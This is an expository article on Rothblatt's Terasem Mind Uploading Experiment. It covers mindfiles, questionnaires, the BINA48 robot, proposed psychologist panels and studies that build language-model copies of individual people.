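# Rothblatt's Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment: building digital persons from personal records

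## What Rothblatt proposed and the ideas behind it

The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment is a plan to test whether software can reproduce a particular person's mind from records of their life. Volunteers store videos, photographs, writings and answers to long questionnaires. Programmers, now or decades from now, write software designed to use a volunteer's records to think and respond as the volunteer would. Psychologists then interview the software and judge whether it is equivalent to the person. Martine Rothblatt set out the plan in "The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment", published in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in June 2012. Mind uploading means moving or copying a mind from a brain to a computer, and most proposals for it start from the brain, while Rothblatt's starts from what a person has said, written and done.

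Rothblatt, an American lawyer, came to the subject from business. She created the satellite radio company SiriusXM and in 1996 founded the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, which she still chairs and runs, according to the company's biography of her, *Martine Rothblatt Ph.D., J.D., M.B.A*. She also holds a doctorate in medical ethics from the University of London, and the experiment borrows much from medicine, including informed consent and reliance on expert examiners.

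### The Terasem organisations

After reading Octavia Butler's Parable novels, Rothblatt and her wife Bina founded Terasem, a movement whose name joins "Earth" and "seed". Its stated purpose is to teach the public that greatly extending human life is practical and necessary. Its four articles of belief are that life is purposeful, death is optional, God is technological and love is essential.

Two Terasem charities divided the experiment between them. Terasem Movement, Inc., in Florida, ran CyBeRev, a website that collected people's records. Terasem Movement Foundation, in Vermont, runs a similar website, LifeNaut, and looks after BINA48, a talking robot that draws on Bina Rothblatt's memories. The charities merged under the Foundation's name on 1 April 2021, according to a notice in Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, and Terasem lists the Florida charity as dissolved.

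The movement also includes a religious body, Terasem Movement Transreligion, whose adherents call themselves "joiners". According to Turing Church, a site written by a joiner, they gather online on the tenth of every month. The Transreligion also publishes the movement's journals, including Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2025), in which Ruben Novoa reviews the project's progress. Much of the writing about the experiment comes from the movement itself. The first sketch of it, a lecture that Rothblatt gave in July 2007, appeared in Terasem's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2008) while Rothblatt was editor-in-chief. The 2012 paper, however, appeared in a journal that Terasem did not own.

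### Mindfile, mindware and mindclone

Rothblatt uses the term "mindfile" for the stored digital record of one person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. She lists these seven categories, in varying order, in nearly everything she has written on the subject. In *Mindclone Technoselves*, Rothblatt (2013) describes the mindfile as a database and mindware as the software that operates on it to produce a mindclone. The person who supplied the records, living or dead, is the biological original.

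The proposal depends mostly on mindware, which Rothblatt compares in *What is Mindware?* to an operating system with an enormous number of possible settings. In a passage Hiscott quotes from her book *Virtually Human* (2014), she likens the settings to the sliders in editing software. Mindware would work out from the mindfile how a person connects one thing with another. For most people, the word "apple" brings up a taste, some pictures, an orchard and a shelf in a shop, and some of these associations are pleasant and others not. The software would store the same links, each with a positive or negative value and a probability, so that it would bring up apples in conversation where the person would have.

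Rothblatt compares the procedure to how a police sketch artist works, picking the nearest basic type of face and then adding and correcting details as witnesses supply them. Where a mindfile lacks the answer, mindware would fill the gap by interpolation, reasoned guesswork or general information about people of the same background. A mindclone would therefore contain some material that did not come from the biological original.

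Rothblatt acknowledges that the experiment depends on the assumption that thoughts and feelings are patterns among symbols, and that the same patterns can exist in a brain and in a computer. She does not claim to have proved this, but says that nobody can currently disprove it or rival theories of consciousness.

Rothblatt's definitions of the end product vary. In *What Are Mindclones?*, a 2009 post on her blog, a mindclone has all of a person's thoughts and feelings and "is experiencing reality" from the standpoint of its machine. The 2013 chapter defines it as a software-based mind that experts judge close enough to the brain-based original to share a single identity. A program that satisfied every examiner but experienced nothing would therefore be a mindclone under the 2013 definition but not the 2009 one. Her definitions of mindware differ in a similar way. In the 2007 lecture it only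 had to "mimic" the patterns of whoever supplied the data, while in *What is Mindware?* it thinks and feels as a human mind does. These differences matter for the experiment because the psychologists can measure mimicry directly but can only infer experience.

### Bemes

The mindfile grew out of an older idea about what makes up a person. In an article based on a Stanford University lecture, Rothblatt (2006) introduced the word "beme" for a unit of individual character. Her examples are smiles, elements of someone's paranoia, the memory of a first bike ride and a love of lasagna. She modeled the word on "meme", Richard Dawkins's term for a unit of culture, such as a tune or a catchphrase, that passes from one mind to another. Unlike memes, whose meanings many people share, a beme belongs to one person's character. Rothblatt also compared bemes to genes, saying that bemes specify a mind in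 the on/off code of a computer much as genes specify a body in a code of four molecules.

Rothblatt (2006) calls organised bemes Beme Neural Architecture, or BNA, to match DNA. The article already contains the basic idea of the experiment. She writes that copying one's bemes would produce a "mind file", but that extending a person's consciousness would also require mindware, which did not yet exist.

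*Are we Transbemans yet?* (Rothblatt, 2008) derives "beme" differently, from "morpheme", the linguistic term for the smallest unit of meaning. A beme here is the smallest unit of someone's essential nature, and the examples now include the image of one's mother and a preference for honesty. A "transbeman" is a being that exists partly in flesh and partly as stored bemes. Rothblatt thought many people were already partly transbeman because they kept their photographs, blogs and music on computers.

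Most of that essay is a political argument. Biologists define a species by interbreeding, but Rothblatt wanted a wider definition, based on shared bemes, so that conscious software would belong to the same community as human beings from the start. She also refused to call an uploaded person an artificial intelligence. She considered the uploaded mind a natural mind in a new medium, not an imitation, and called it "transferred consciousness".

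The question most relevant to the experiment is how many bemes a faithful copy needs. Rothblatt suggested a Human Bemone Project, modelled on the Human Genome Project, to list the kinds of beme that people have. It would not record every individual's version of each, just as geneticists listed human genes without first cataloguing all their variants. She thought the project was feasible because psychologists had already broken personality down into traits and anthropologists had compiled lists of human beliefs and values.

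Rothblatt guessed that a copy needs far fewer bemes than a person has lived through, because people forget most of what happens to them and their patterns of thought and behaviour stay fairly constant. She pointed out that a compact disc sounds equivalent to a concert even though it does not reproduce it exactly. She repeated a common estimate that everything a typical person remembers amounts to one terabyte. In 2006 she had calculated that Gordon Bell, who was digitising his life for a Microsoft project at about a gigabyte a month, would need 83 years to accumulate that much. She left it to trial and error to determine which bemes a copy requires and what share of the total they make up.

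The 2012 paper uses the word "beme" only in its reference list, but the experiment's whole design is based on the idea. Rothblatt had earlier sorted bemes under the same seven headings that the mindfile uses. The experiment makes sense only if a character can be divided into pieces that can be stored in a file and reassembled by software.

### Two hypotheses and one test

Terasem's programme consists of two claims, which the movement calls the Terasem Hypotheses. The first is that sufficiently detailed data about a person, combined with future consciousness software, can produce a conscious analog of that person. The second is that the analog can then move into a biological or nanotechnological body and have a life comparable to that of someone born in the ordinary way. Both hypotheses are older than the paper. *Marketing Transhumanism*, a sceptical First Things post about LifeNaut, quoted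 them in January 2008.

The claim about bodies is the more remote of the two. *Are we Transbemans yet?* describes two kinds of physical body. One would be built atom by atom with nanotechnology and have the sensations of the original. The other would be a flesh body that technicians would grow from a single cell and keep without an identity of its own until a mind was ready to enter it. A third option, and the easiest, was a virtual body in a simulated world. Terasem Movement Foundation has made one small preparation by inviting LifeNaut users, since 2010, to add a DNA sample, or "biofile", to their records. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported a one-time fee of $99 for a kit to collect cells from inside the cheek. The Foundation then keeps the cells in liquid nitrogen at minus 190 degrees Celsius.

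The 2012 paper leaves all of this aside and tests only whether a mindfile and mindware can produce the conscious analog. The 2007 lecture had a bolder hypothesis, that "digitally stored reflections of consciousness can regenerate the source consciousness". That would mean the return of the same consciousness, while an analog could be something less.

Rothblatt's stated motive in the 2012 paper is "techno-immortality", the survival of a person by technical means after the body has died. In the 2007 lecture, she said that 200,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that medicine might learn to cure within ten to thirty years. If a person's consciousness could be kept in a machine until then, the person could resume life afterwards. She also had long space voyages in mind, since a ship that carried minds without bodies could be far smaller.

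A hope of this kind needs a definition of mind that does not tie it to the brain. In the experiment, a mind consists of what the seven headings cover: one person's mannerisms, personality, recollections, feelings, beliefs, attitudes and values. In the lecture, Rothblatt similarly defines consciousness as the pattern in how one individual characteristically thinks and feels, and she counts what that individual remembers and perceives as part of it. Neither definition mentions an organ, so someone who accepts them can regard the death of the brain as the loss of one copy of the pattern.

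### Records instead of brain tissue

Most researchers who take uploading seriously have in mind a different procedure, whole brain emulation, which would scan a brain and simulate its structure. All the processes of the brain would then run on some other kind of machinery, as Fight Aging!'s *Mind Uploading at the International Journal of Machine Consciousness* puts it. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two methods, in which engineers either gradually replace parts of the brain or scan it and load the result into a computer. Both methods work on the brain itself. Rothblatt instead proposes scanning what the mind has produced because, she writes in *What is Mindware?*, a mind is not a document that one can lay on a photocopier.

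She defends this approach by comparing aeroplanes with birds. An aeroplane flies without copying a bird's anatomy, and software might likewise think as a person does without copying the person's neurons. The 2007 lecture closes with an earlier version, in which people thought flight required feathers until the Wright brothers showed otherwise. The comparison works for flight because anyone can see whether a machine stays in the air, whatever it is made of. There is no equally clear sign that a particular person's mind is present, and Rothblatt's panel of psychologists is an attempt to supply one.

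The choice of route also changes what a volunteer has to provide. Emulation requires a brain in good enough condition to scan, while a mindfile requires a computer and a lot of patience, so Terasem could start collecting mindfiles years before anyone had software to run them. However, a mindfile can hold only what someone has expressed, recorded or answered. It would lack a memory that the person never mentioned, though the brain might still contain it.

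Rothblatt's paper appeared in the June 2012 issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, a special issue on uploading guest-edited by Ben Goertzel and Matthew Ikle'. Goertzel's page *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* lists the contents. Rothblatt's paper was an outlier because most of the technical papers follow the brain-scanning route. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist and a leading advocate of emulation, contributed two of these, and Diana Deca surveyed the tools available for it.

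"Whole-Personality Emulation", by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, directly follows Rothblatt's paper and comes closest to supporting it. Its title replaces the "brain" of "whole-brain emulation" with "personality". Bainbridge's support is not independent. Years before the special issue, he had written the questions that CyBeRev asked its volunteers, and he later co-edited Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*.

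## Collecting a mindfile and building software to run it

In 2012, a volunteer could start a mindfile for free on either of Terasem's websites, CyBeRev and LifeNaut. Some of the tools Rothblatt lists in the 2012 paper take in material the volunteer already has, while others ask questions to draw out new material. The plan also includes importance weights from 1 to 10, which would help an engineer tell which items in a folder of ten thousand mattered most to their owner.

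Each site had about 500 participants in August 2011. LifeNaut reportedly had 47,000 sign-ups by 2015, but that figure does not show how many people had stored enough to take part in a test, because the site asks for no proof of identity and people can register and never return. Terasem's journal gave no newer total when it introduced LifeNaut's current questionnaires in 2024, or in its articles on the project in 2025 and 2026.

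Bruce Duncan, who runs Terasem Movement Foundation, and the developer Matthew Stevenson finished merging the two sites in 2024, as Ruben Novoa notes in his 2025 review for Terasem. Novoa, an Argentine neuroradiologist and vice president of the Transreligion, advises newcomers to keep a diary, upload annotated photographs and videos, and complete every questionnaire. He estimates that a strong mindfile takes about five years at twenty minutes a day (roughly 600 hours). He prefers short clips of everyday moods and gestures to holiday footage, and he recommends adding contributions from friends, family and colleagues, without which a mindfile consists almost entirely of what people say about themselves.

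Novoa lets each volunteer decide whether to record painful experiences, though he acknowledges that omitting them might distort the reconstructed personality. Software could not easily correct for this, since nothing in the file would show that anything was missing.

### Bainbridge's questionnaires

Bainbridge began work on the sites' longest questionnaires before Terasem existed. One of them grew out of a question he added to an online survey in the late 1990s, which asked people to imagine the world a century later (Bainbridge, 2006). About 20,000 people replied to the survey, which the National Geographic Society supported, and he reduced their answers to 2,000 separate predictions. These became a module called The Year 2100, in which a person rates how likely each prediction is and how good it would be. The two ratings are more useful together than either is alone. For example, the predictions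 that someone considers wonderful but unlikely roughly describe that person's utopia.

Rothblatt credits Bainbridge with more than 100,000 statements, each of which the volunteer rates from −5 to +5 for agreement and again for importance. In 2006, Bainbridge counted 22,000 statements with two answers each, or 44,000 measurements, in eleven modules on subjects including beliefs, foods and associations between words. Another module, then under development, would add 100,000 measurements by having people rate 5,000 events, 1,000 of them from their own lives, for each of twenty emotions. Bainbridge may have written many more statements by 2012, but Rothblatt's number is more likely a count of answers.

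Her scale does not match either. According to Stevenson and Bainbridge's 2024 article for Terasem, CyBeRev used a scale from −4 to +4 with no zero, so every answer had to lean one way or the other. The site presented the two questions as the sides of an eight-by-eight grid, and the volunteer clicked one of its 64 squares. Stevenson and Bainbridge found that the answers bunched in the four corners and that many people had treated the grid as though it had 4 or 16 squares, which they attribute to decision fatigue. A choice among 64 squares can record six bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), but a choice among four corners records only two, so volunteers who stuck to the corners gave about a third of the detail the grid could have recorded.

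In the LifeNaut version, launched in September 2024, users answer the two questions separately on nine-point scales centered on zero. This version is also much shorter, with four Bainbridge modules of 500 items each (The Year 2100, Beliefs, Experiences and Self), personality tests of 120 and 486 questions, and a gratitude test. At ten seconds an item, the four modules take less than six hours, compared with about 61 hours for the 22,000 statements of 2006.

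The choice of items limits what the answers can record. Most of the 500 items in Experiences came from what 1,025 members of a multinational religious group wrote about their recent lives. Stevenson and Bainbridge tried to balance these with items from other surveys and from official lists of occupations.

The questionnaires also depend on how people see themselves. In a 2023 article for Terasem, Bainbridge used data from an Android app, developed with Rothblatt's support, in which 5,081 residents of the United States rated 100 personality items twice, once for how good it is for a person to have the trait and once for how much they had it themselves. For "have a rich vocabulary", the correlation between the two ratings was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. People tend to credit themselves with traits they admire, so their self-ratings add less information than they seem to. Bainbridge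 writes that complete validity might also require measuring how people behave in real settings.

### How much a mindfile has to hold

Rothblatt argues that a mindfile can hold enough of a person partly because a short list of traits can describe a great many different people. The 2012 paper uses the standard formula for combinations, n! / (r!(n − r)!), which gives the number of ways to pick r items from a list of n when order does not matter. Picking 4 traits from a list of 24 gives (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), or 10,626 different sets.

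With 8 billion people alive, however, about 753,000 would share each set on average. The list would need 664 traits before the possible sets of four outnumbered humanity. Recording more answers about each person works much better than lengthening the list. Each yes-or-no answer can double the number of possible files, so 33 answers are enough to single out anyone alive if the answers are independent and evenly split. Bainbridge's questionnaires would probably single someone out within a few dozen statements, even if that person clicked only the corners of the grid.

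But reproducing a person is much harder than telling people apart. A fingerprint identifies its owner without indicating how that person would comfort a friend. Common traits can combine in enough ways that a file built from them need not make everyone alike, but this does not show that the traits on the list determine what a particular person would say next.

Rothblatt also argues from the size of human memory that a few gigabytes would be enough, far less than the terabyte she gave in earlier writing. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated, partly from the rates at which people take in and lose information, that an adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. By that estimate, a few gigabytes would be ample.

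| Quantity | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out one person among 8 billion | 33 | about 4 |
| All answers to LifeNaut's four Bainbridge modules and two longer personality tests | at most 14,600 | 1.8 kilobytes |
| Two answers, from −5 to +5, to each of 100,000 statements | at most 692,000 | 86 kilobytes |
| An adult's memory, on Landauer's estimate | 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| Rothblatt's "few gigabytes", taken as three | 24 billion | 3 gigabytes |

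Even the largest questionnaire Rothblatt describes would supply less than a thousandth of Landauer's total, so nearly all the rest would have to come from diaries, conversations and recordings. An hour of phone video can take up more than a gigabyte, but most of those bytes encode colours and sounds, and very few encode anything the person remembers. A mindfile could therefore be many times larger than Landauer's figure and still lack most of the memories he was counting.

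Landauer also speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than the stored information needs. If he was right, a mindfile of the correct size would contain a person's memories but not the means of using them, which mindware would have to provide.

### The first attempts at mindware

Two teams built early chatbots for the experiment. One team based its program on Jabberwacky, a chatbot that stores past conversations and searches them for a line that fits the current one. The other team's program resembled A.L.I.C.E., which compares the user's words with prewritten patterns and returns the reply attached to the best match. This program also used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so it could match a question about a car to an entry about an automobile.

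Software of this kind treats a mindfile as a store of possible replies. It returns an entry that resembles the question, or a general-purpose remark if nothing fits. This can be convincing while the conversation stays close to the file, because the reply may be a story in the person's own words. But the software cannot work out what the person would think about a subject missing from the file, which is what Rothblatt wants mindware to do. She allows 20 to 30 years for programmers to replace these programs with better ones, while the mindfiles remain in storage. Counting from 2012, that period ends between 2032 and 2042.

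### BINA48

The best-known attempt to build a robot that speaks from a mindfile is BINA48, a robotic head and shoulders with the face of Bina Rothblatt. Martine Rothblatt commissioned it in 2007 from Hanson Robotics, which released it in 2010. Under its rubber skin, 32 motors produce 64 facial gestures. Speech-recognition software turns a visitor's words into text, and two cameras with face-recognition software identify frequent visitors. The personal material comes from interviews with Bina Rothblatt. The robot runs on a mix of off-the-shelf and custom software and is connected to the internet.

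Reporters began interviewing the robot almost at once. Amy Harmon of The New York Times interviewed it on camera in June 2010. Jon Ronson visited it in Vermont and described the meeting in his book *Lost at Sea* (2012). Its answers to him were mostly babble, and at one point an attendant had to switch it off and on again, but near the end it answered questions about Bina Rothblatt's brother clearly and accurately.

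Those answers almost certainly came from the interviews, since a general-purpose chatbot would have had no information about the brother. The source of the babble is less clear. The speech recognition may have transcribed Ronson's words incorrectly, so that the chatbot searched for the wrong words, or the general software may have generated replies when the interviews contained nothing relevant. An engineer would need a log of where each reply came from to tell which happened, since a transcript doesn't show this.

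Later additions made the sources harder to separate. William Barry, an educator, built material on educational theory into the software. The robot then took part in a university course as a student, and in 2018 it helped Barry teach a class at the United States Military Academy. These appearances did not test how closely it resembled Bina Rothblatt. In July 2019 the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that the robot had completed university courses but struggled with simple conversation. The robot later gained a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next word. A language model can talk smoothly about almost anything without drawing on the interviews, so fluent speech from the robot is now weaker evidence that the mindfile contributes to what it says.

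The artist Stephanie Dinkins, who is Black, has been recording conversations with BINA48 since 2014 and has criticised how it represents a Black woman. She thinks its programmers, most of them white men, gave it little to say about race that sounded like experience. Her criticism also applies to the method, because interviews capture only what the interviewers think to ask and what the person chooses to tell them. Duncan and the robot appeared with Dinkins and the journalist Latoya Peterson at a New York event on representation in April 2018, and he gave a talk on diversity in AI that June. Within Rothblatt's scheme, the obvious remedy would be to have new interviewers question Bina Rothblatt.

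### LifeNaut answers in a language model

Novoa wrote in his 2025 review for Terasem that no true mindware exists yet. He hopes to see language models combined with ACT-R, and thinks such hybrids could be more human-like and easier to interpret. ACT-R, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, represents human thinking as explicit operations on symbols, and researchers have compared it with brain scans.

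In a 2026 article for Terasem, Bainbridge describes a simpler approach, in which he uploaded LifeNaut volunteers' answers to ChatGPT-4o, with their permission, and told it to respond as the person who gave them. OpenAI released that model in 2024, and newer ones might well do better, but some of the failures came from how he prepared the data.

He selected statements that a volunteer had rated in a certain way and uploaded the text without the ratings. One volunteer had judged 145 predictions unlikely to come true by 2100, including regular commercial flights to the Moon. Given those statements, the chatbot forecast that routine commercial flights to the Moon would be widely available. The volunteer believed the opposite, but nothing in the file showed that, so a more capable model would have had the same problem.

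Another volunteer had rated 78 of the 500 Beliefs statements as totally true, including that there is no life after death and that the soul is a neuronal structure in the brain. When Bainbridge asked the chatbot to summarize the file, it wrote about spiritual connections and realms beyond the tangible. This may have had some basis, since the volunteer also agreed that higher levels of consciousness exist. But the summary left out the volunteer's disbelief in an afterlife, and so lost much of what made their outlook distinctive.

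The results for Experiences were the vaguest. One volunteer reported 120 recent experiences, including cleaning a bathroom, having someone prepare a tax return and attending a family reunion. Other entries were more abstract, such as admiring someone's dedication and succeeding at something that had seemed impossible. When Bainbridge asked the chatbot what it had experienced recently, it wrote about determination, personal growth and warm-hearted people. The answer loosely reflected the abstract entries but left out the bathroom, the tax return and the reunion.

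Some of the detail was probably lost before Bainbridge asked anything, because the service he used converted uploaded files into pairs of questions and answers instead of keeping them in full. The same volunteer had rated "take care of a baby" as an extremely good experience, and the service turned that phrase into general advice about patience and attentiveness. Software that kept the original text would avoid this substitution, but the five-word phrase still doesn't include whose baby it was or what happened.

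Longer records should help, but they also have limits. Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist, builds language-model copies of living people from two-hour interviews. He acknowledges in Scientific American's *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality* that such an interview comes nowhere near capturing a whole person. Bainbridge now wants to experiment with open-ended questions that ask for a paragraph or more. LifeNaut's instructions already suggest that volunteers write down the vivid memories that come back to them as they work through the list.

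## Judging whether the software matches the person

In Rothblatt's plan, psychologists decide whether the mindware has worked. She frames the question as a null hypothesis, a statement that an experiment tries to refute, such as "this drug has no effect". The Terasem null hypothesis is that psychologists will not recognise the software minds as equivalent to the biological originals.

### The panel

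Psychologists first go through the volunteer's mindfile to learn what the person was like. They then interview the software for up to a year and say whether they find it equivalent to the person. They don't need to meet the volunteer, so the test also works for people who have died.

The verdict depends on "preponderance", a term from civil law, where a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. That is a low standard for concluding that someone's mind now runs on a computer. The term also leaves open how many psychologists must agree and how sure each must be. Rothblatt saw this gap, and the 2012 paper recommends "stronger parametrization of endpoint assessment", along with better handling of consent. In a clinical trial, stronger parametrization would mean setting the measure and the passing score before the first patient enrols.

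Rothblatt modeled the year-long interview on the assessment that patients underwent before gender surgery. In the 2007 Terasem lecture, she explains that surgeons waited for reports from two psychologists, who each had to spend 25 hours with the patient over a year and confirm that the wish for surgery was consistent and persistent. She says there is nothing magic about the number. She chose psychologists because courts and doctors already ask them to judge mental states that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a defendant knew right from wrong or whether a patient is competent to consent.

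The precedent of psychologists assessing patients for surgery gives Rothblatt less support than she needs. The psychologist follows one patient to see whether the patient's wish for surgery lasts, and never has to judge whether two patients are the same person. Experience with these assessments therefore gives no error rate for judging whether software matches a person.

### Two teams and a criterion of 0.8

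The lecture contains an earlier design with a numerical pass mark. Two psychologists separately interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and two others do the same with the software. The teams then compare notes. Rothblatt (2008) considers the software to have the same consciousness as the original if both teams agree that it does "with a probability of greater than eighty percent".

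Rothblatt derived the figure from the Self-Consciousness Scale, a questionnaire that measures how much attention people pay to their own feelings and to the impression they make. When students took it twice, two weeks apart, the reliability was 0.84 for the public part and 0.79 for the private part. She reads this as a probability of about 0.8 that the same person will get the same score.

But retest reliability is a correlation. It is high when the people who scored high the first time score high again, and it would not change if everyone's score rose by five points. It does not give the probability that one person repeats a score, let alone the probability that two sets of interview notes describe one mind. It is also unclear how four psychologists would arrive at 0.8. If they vote, three out of four is only 75%, so they would have to be unanimous. If they state how confident they are,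 someone has to check that psychologists who say "80%" are right about 80% of the time, which requires cases where the answer is known.

The older design does have one clear advantage, which is that psychologists interview the original too, so they can compare the software with fresh conversation instead of with the file it runs on. This requires a living volunteer and, if every psychologist does the full 25 hours, 100 hours of interviews per copy. Rothblatt suggested automating one or both teams. A language model could now do the interviewing, but if the mindclone runs on a similar model, an automated judge might accept bland, fluent answers that a human judge would recognize as out of character.

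### How it differs from Turing's test

Alan Turing's 1950 test also uses conversation to answer a question about minds. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. Rothblatt's psychologists already know they are talking to software, and they judge whether it matches one particular person.

*Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) distinguishes likeness to a target person from likeness to human beings in general, and software can have one without the other. In one Turing test it cites, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human more than 70% of the time when it played a persona, but it failed without one. An invented persona that resembles no actual person is therefore enough to pass such a test. Conversely, a mindclone that admitted to being software would fail Turing's test but could still pass Rothblatt's.

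Knowing that the interviewee is software protects the psychologists from one kind of deception, but leaves them open for a whole year to bias from their own expectations, for or against it. If the original person is alive, or left conversations that the programmers never saw, judges could instead read pairs of unlabelled transcripts and say which came from the person. Brunet's scoring rule would suit this test. The judge's advantage is |2 × accuracy − 1|, and the copy's score is 1 minus that advantage. Judges who are right 50% of the time cannot tell the two apart, so the copy scores 1. At 75% it scores 0.5. A judge who is always wrong gives the copy a score of 0, since nobody can be wrong every time without detecting a difference.

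### The appeal to Popper

Rothblatt defends the experiment as science by the standard of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that some observation must be able to refute a scientific claim. The null hypothesis meets this standard because a single software mind that convinces the panel would refute it.

However, Terasem cares about the positive claim, its hypothesis that software can produce a conscious analog of a person. If the panel says no, Rothblatt's response is that the file needs to be larger and the software better, and the programmers try again. Even a hundred failures would not refute the claim. Popper treated bare statements that something exists as unfalsifiable for this reason, since nobody can finish looking.

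A deadline would make the positive claim testable. For example, Terasem could publish a panel's rules now and predict that at least one mindfile built up over Novoa's 600 hours will pass the panel in 2042, when the time Rothblatt allows for mindware runs out, using the best software then available. If none passed, the failure would count against the hypothesis. Defenders could still propose a new date, but their first prediction would have publicly failed.

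### Three faults and their remedies

The software is built from the mindfile, and the psychologists judge it against the same mindfile. Suppose a volunteer's diary describes a first bike ride. A psychologist reads the entry and asks about the ride, and the software finds the entry and repeats it. The match is perfect, but an ordinary search program could have produced it. The remedy is for a third party to withhold part of the mindfile before anyone builds the software, and for the psychologists to test the software on that part.

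Splitting the records takes some care because people repeat themselves. The same bike ride may turn up in a diary, a video and a questionnaire, and software that has one version will seem to have predicted the others. Some held-out facts are also unfair tests, such as the name of a childhood dog, which no mindware could work out from entries that never mention it. Opinions, decisions and ways of telling a story make better test material, because the rest of the file should give some basis for predicting them.

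Rothblatt also excludes psychologists who deny that a machine could be conscious, since they might vote no regardless of what the software did. But removing only the people inclined to say no raises the pass rate for bad copies as well as good ones. It would be better to choose panelists whatever their views on machine consciousness and ask them only whether the software responds as this person would, which someone who thinks machines can't be conscious can still answer.

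Finally, the design has no control. The psychologists only see software paired with the person it was modelled on, so a "yes" does not show they would have said "no" to software modelled on someone else. Organisers could mix in mismatched pairs, giving a psychologist one volunteer's mindfile and software built from another's. The two volunteers should be similar in age, background and politics, or the test will be too easy.

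Suppose, as an invented example, that five judges vote independently and a copy passes with at least four "yes" votes. If each judge says yes half the time at random, 6 of the 32 equally likely voting patterns have enough yeses (five with exactly four and one with all five), so 18.75% of copies pass. If the judges say yes 70% of the time, still without regard to quality, the pass rate is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or about 53%.

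Repeated attempts make a pass by chance more likely. If programmers bring a rejected copy back to a new panel each time, and the judges decide by coin toss, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.8125⁵, or about 65%. Judges who confer would also not be independent, and one persuasive member could sway the others.

Mismatched pairs would reveal a panel like this, but only if there were many of them. If a panel rejected all of ten mismatched pairs, its true rate of false passes could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Rejecting all of fifty would lower that limit to about 6%. Testing fifty mismatched pairs is hardly practical when interviews last up to a year, so a serious version of the experiment would probably need much shorter interviews.

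### Experts on Daniel Dennett

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, describes the experiment most similar to Rothblatt's panel. The researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, collecting four answers from the model to each question without picking the best. For each question, participants saw all five answers and tried to identify Dennett's.

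Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and the researchers expected experts on Dennett's work to reach 80%. The 25 experts were right 51% of the time. If each expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, they recognised it about 39% of the time. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well, at 48%. The 98 members of the public, who only had to pick out a human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

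This design avoids several of the faults in Rothblatt's. The judges did not know which answers came from the machine, the questions were new, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked the output for copied text. But the test was also much easier for the software, because the judges could not ask follow-up questions and Dennett's published philosophy leaves out most of what a mindfile is supposed to hold. Even so, the experts beat chance by a wide margin, so the model did not pass as Dennett, though newer models would presumably do better.

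### Copies of a thousand people

Other researchers have compared the person's answers directly with the software's, without using judges. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, to a language model and told it to imitate the person. Both the person and the model then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey.

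The copies gave the same answers as their originals 68.85% of the time. The people themselves matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the main result, 0.85. Copies built only from a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 0.71, so the two-hour interviews added 0.14. On economic games played for real money, the interviews did not significantly reduce the copies' error.

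The retest is valuable for Rothblatt's experiment because it measures how closely people match their own earlier results. If a panel required perfect consistency from a mindclone, the original person would not meet that standard either.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built *Twin-2K-500*, a public dataset for the same purpose. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over three sessions in early 2025. The researchers built each "digital twin", a language model instructed to answer as one person, from 412 of the answers and held out the other 88 for testing. In a fourth session, people answered the 88 questions again, and their new answers matched their earlier ones with 81.7% accuracy. The twins' accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

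A follow-up found much less success than that result suggests. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods, and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer was to the person's on the answer scale, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

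| What the software knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No language model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A twin can score well on accuracy by giving typical answers, since most people are fairly close to typical. The correlation is more relevant to Rothblatt because it shows whether people who answer higher than others have twins that also do. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins differed too little from one another, leaned on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than their originals. A panel given no mismatched pairs could easily miss the first two problems, since a twin that answers like a typical retired teacher from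 Ohio would resemble many of the retired teachers there.

Later work is more encouraging. In a revision of their study, Park and colleagues gave a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, both interviews and survey answers. The resulting copies agreed with the people they were based on 73% of the time and with a generic copy, built with no personal information, 64% of the time. Copies built from demographics alone agreed more often with the generic copy (75%) than with the person (61%). Most of the success did not come from looking up answers, since the interviews directly state the answer to only about one in ten survey questions.

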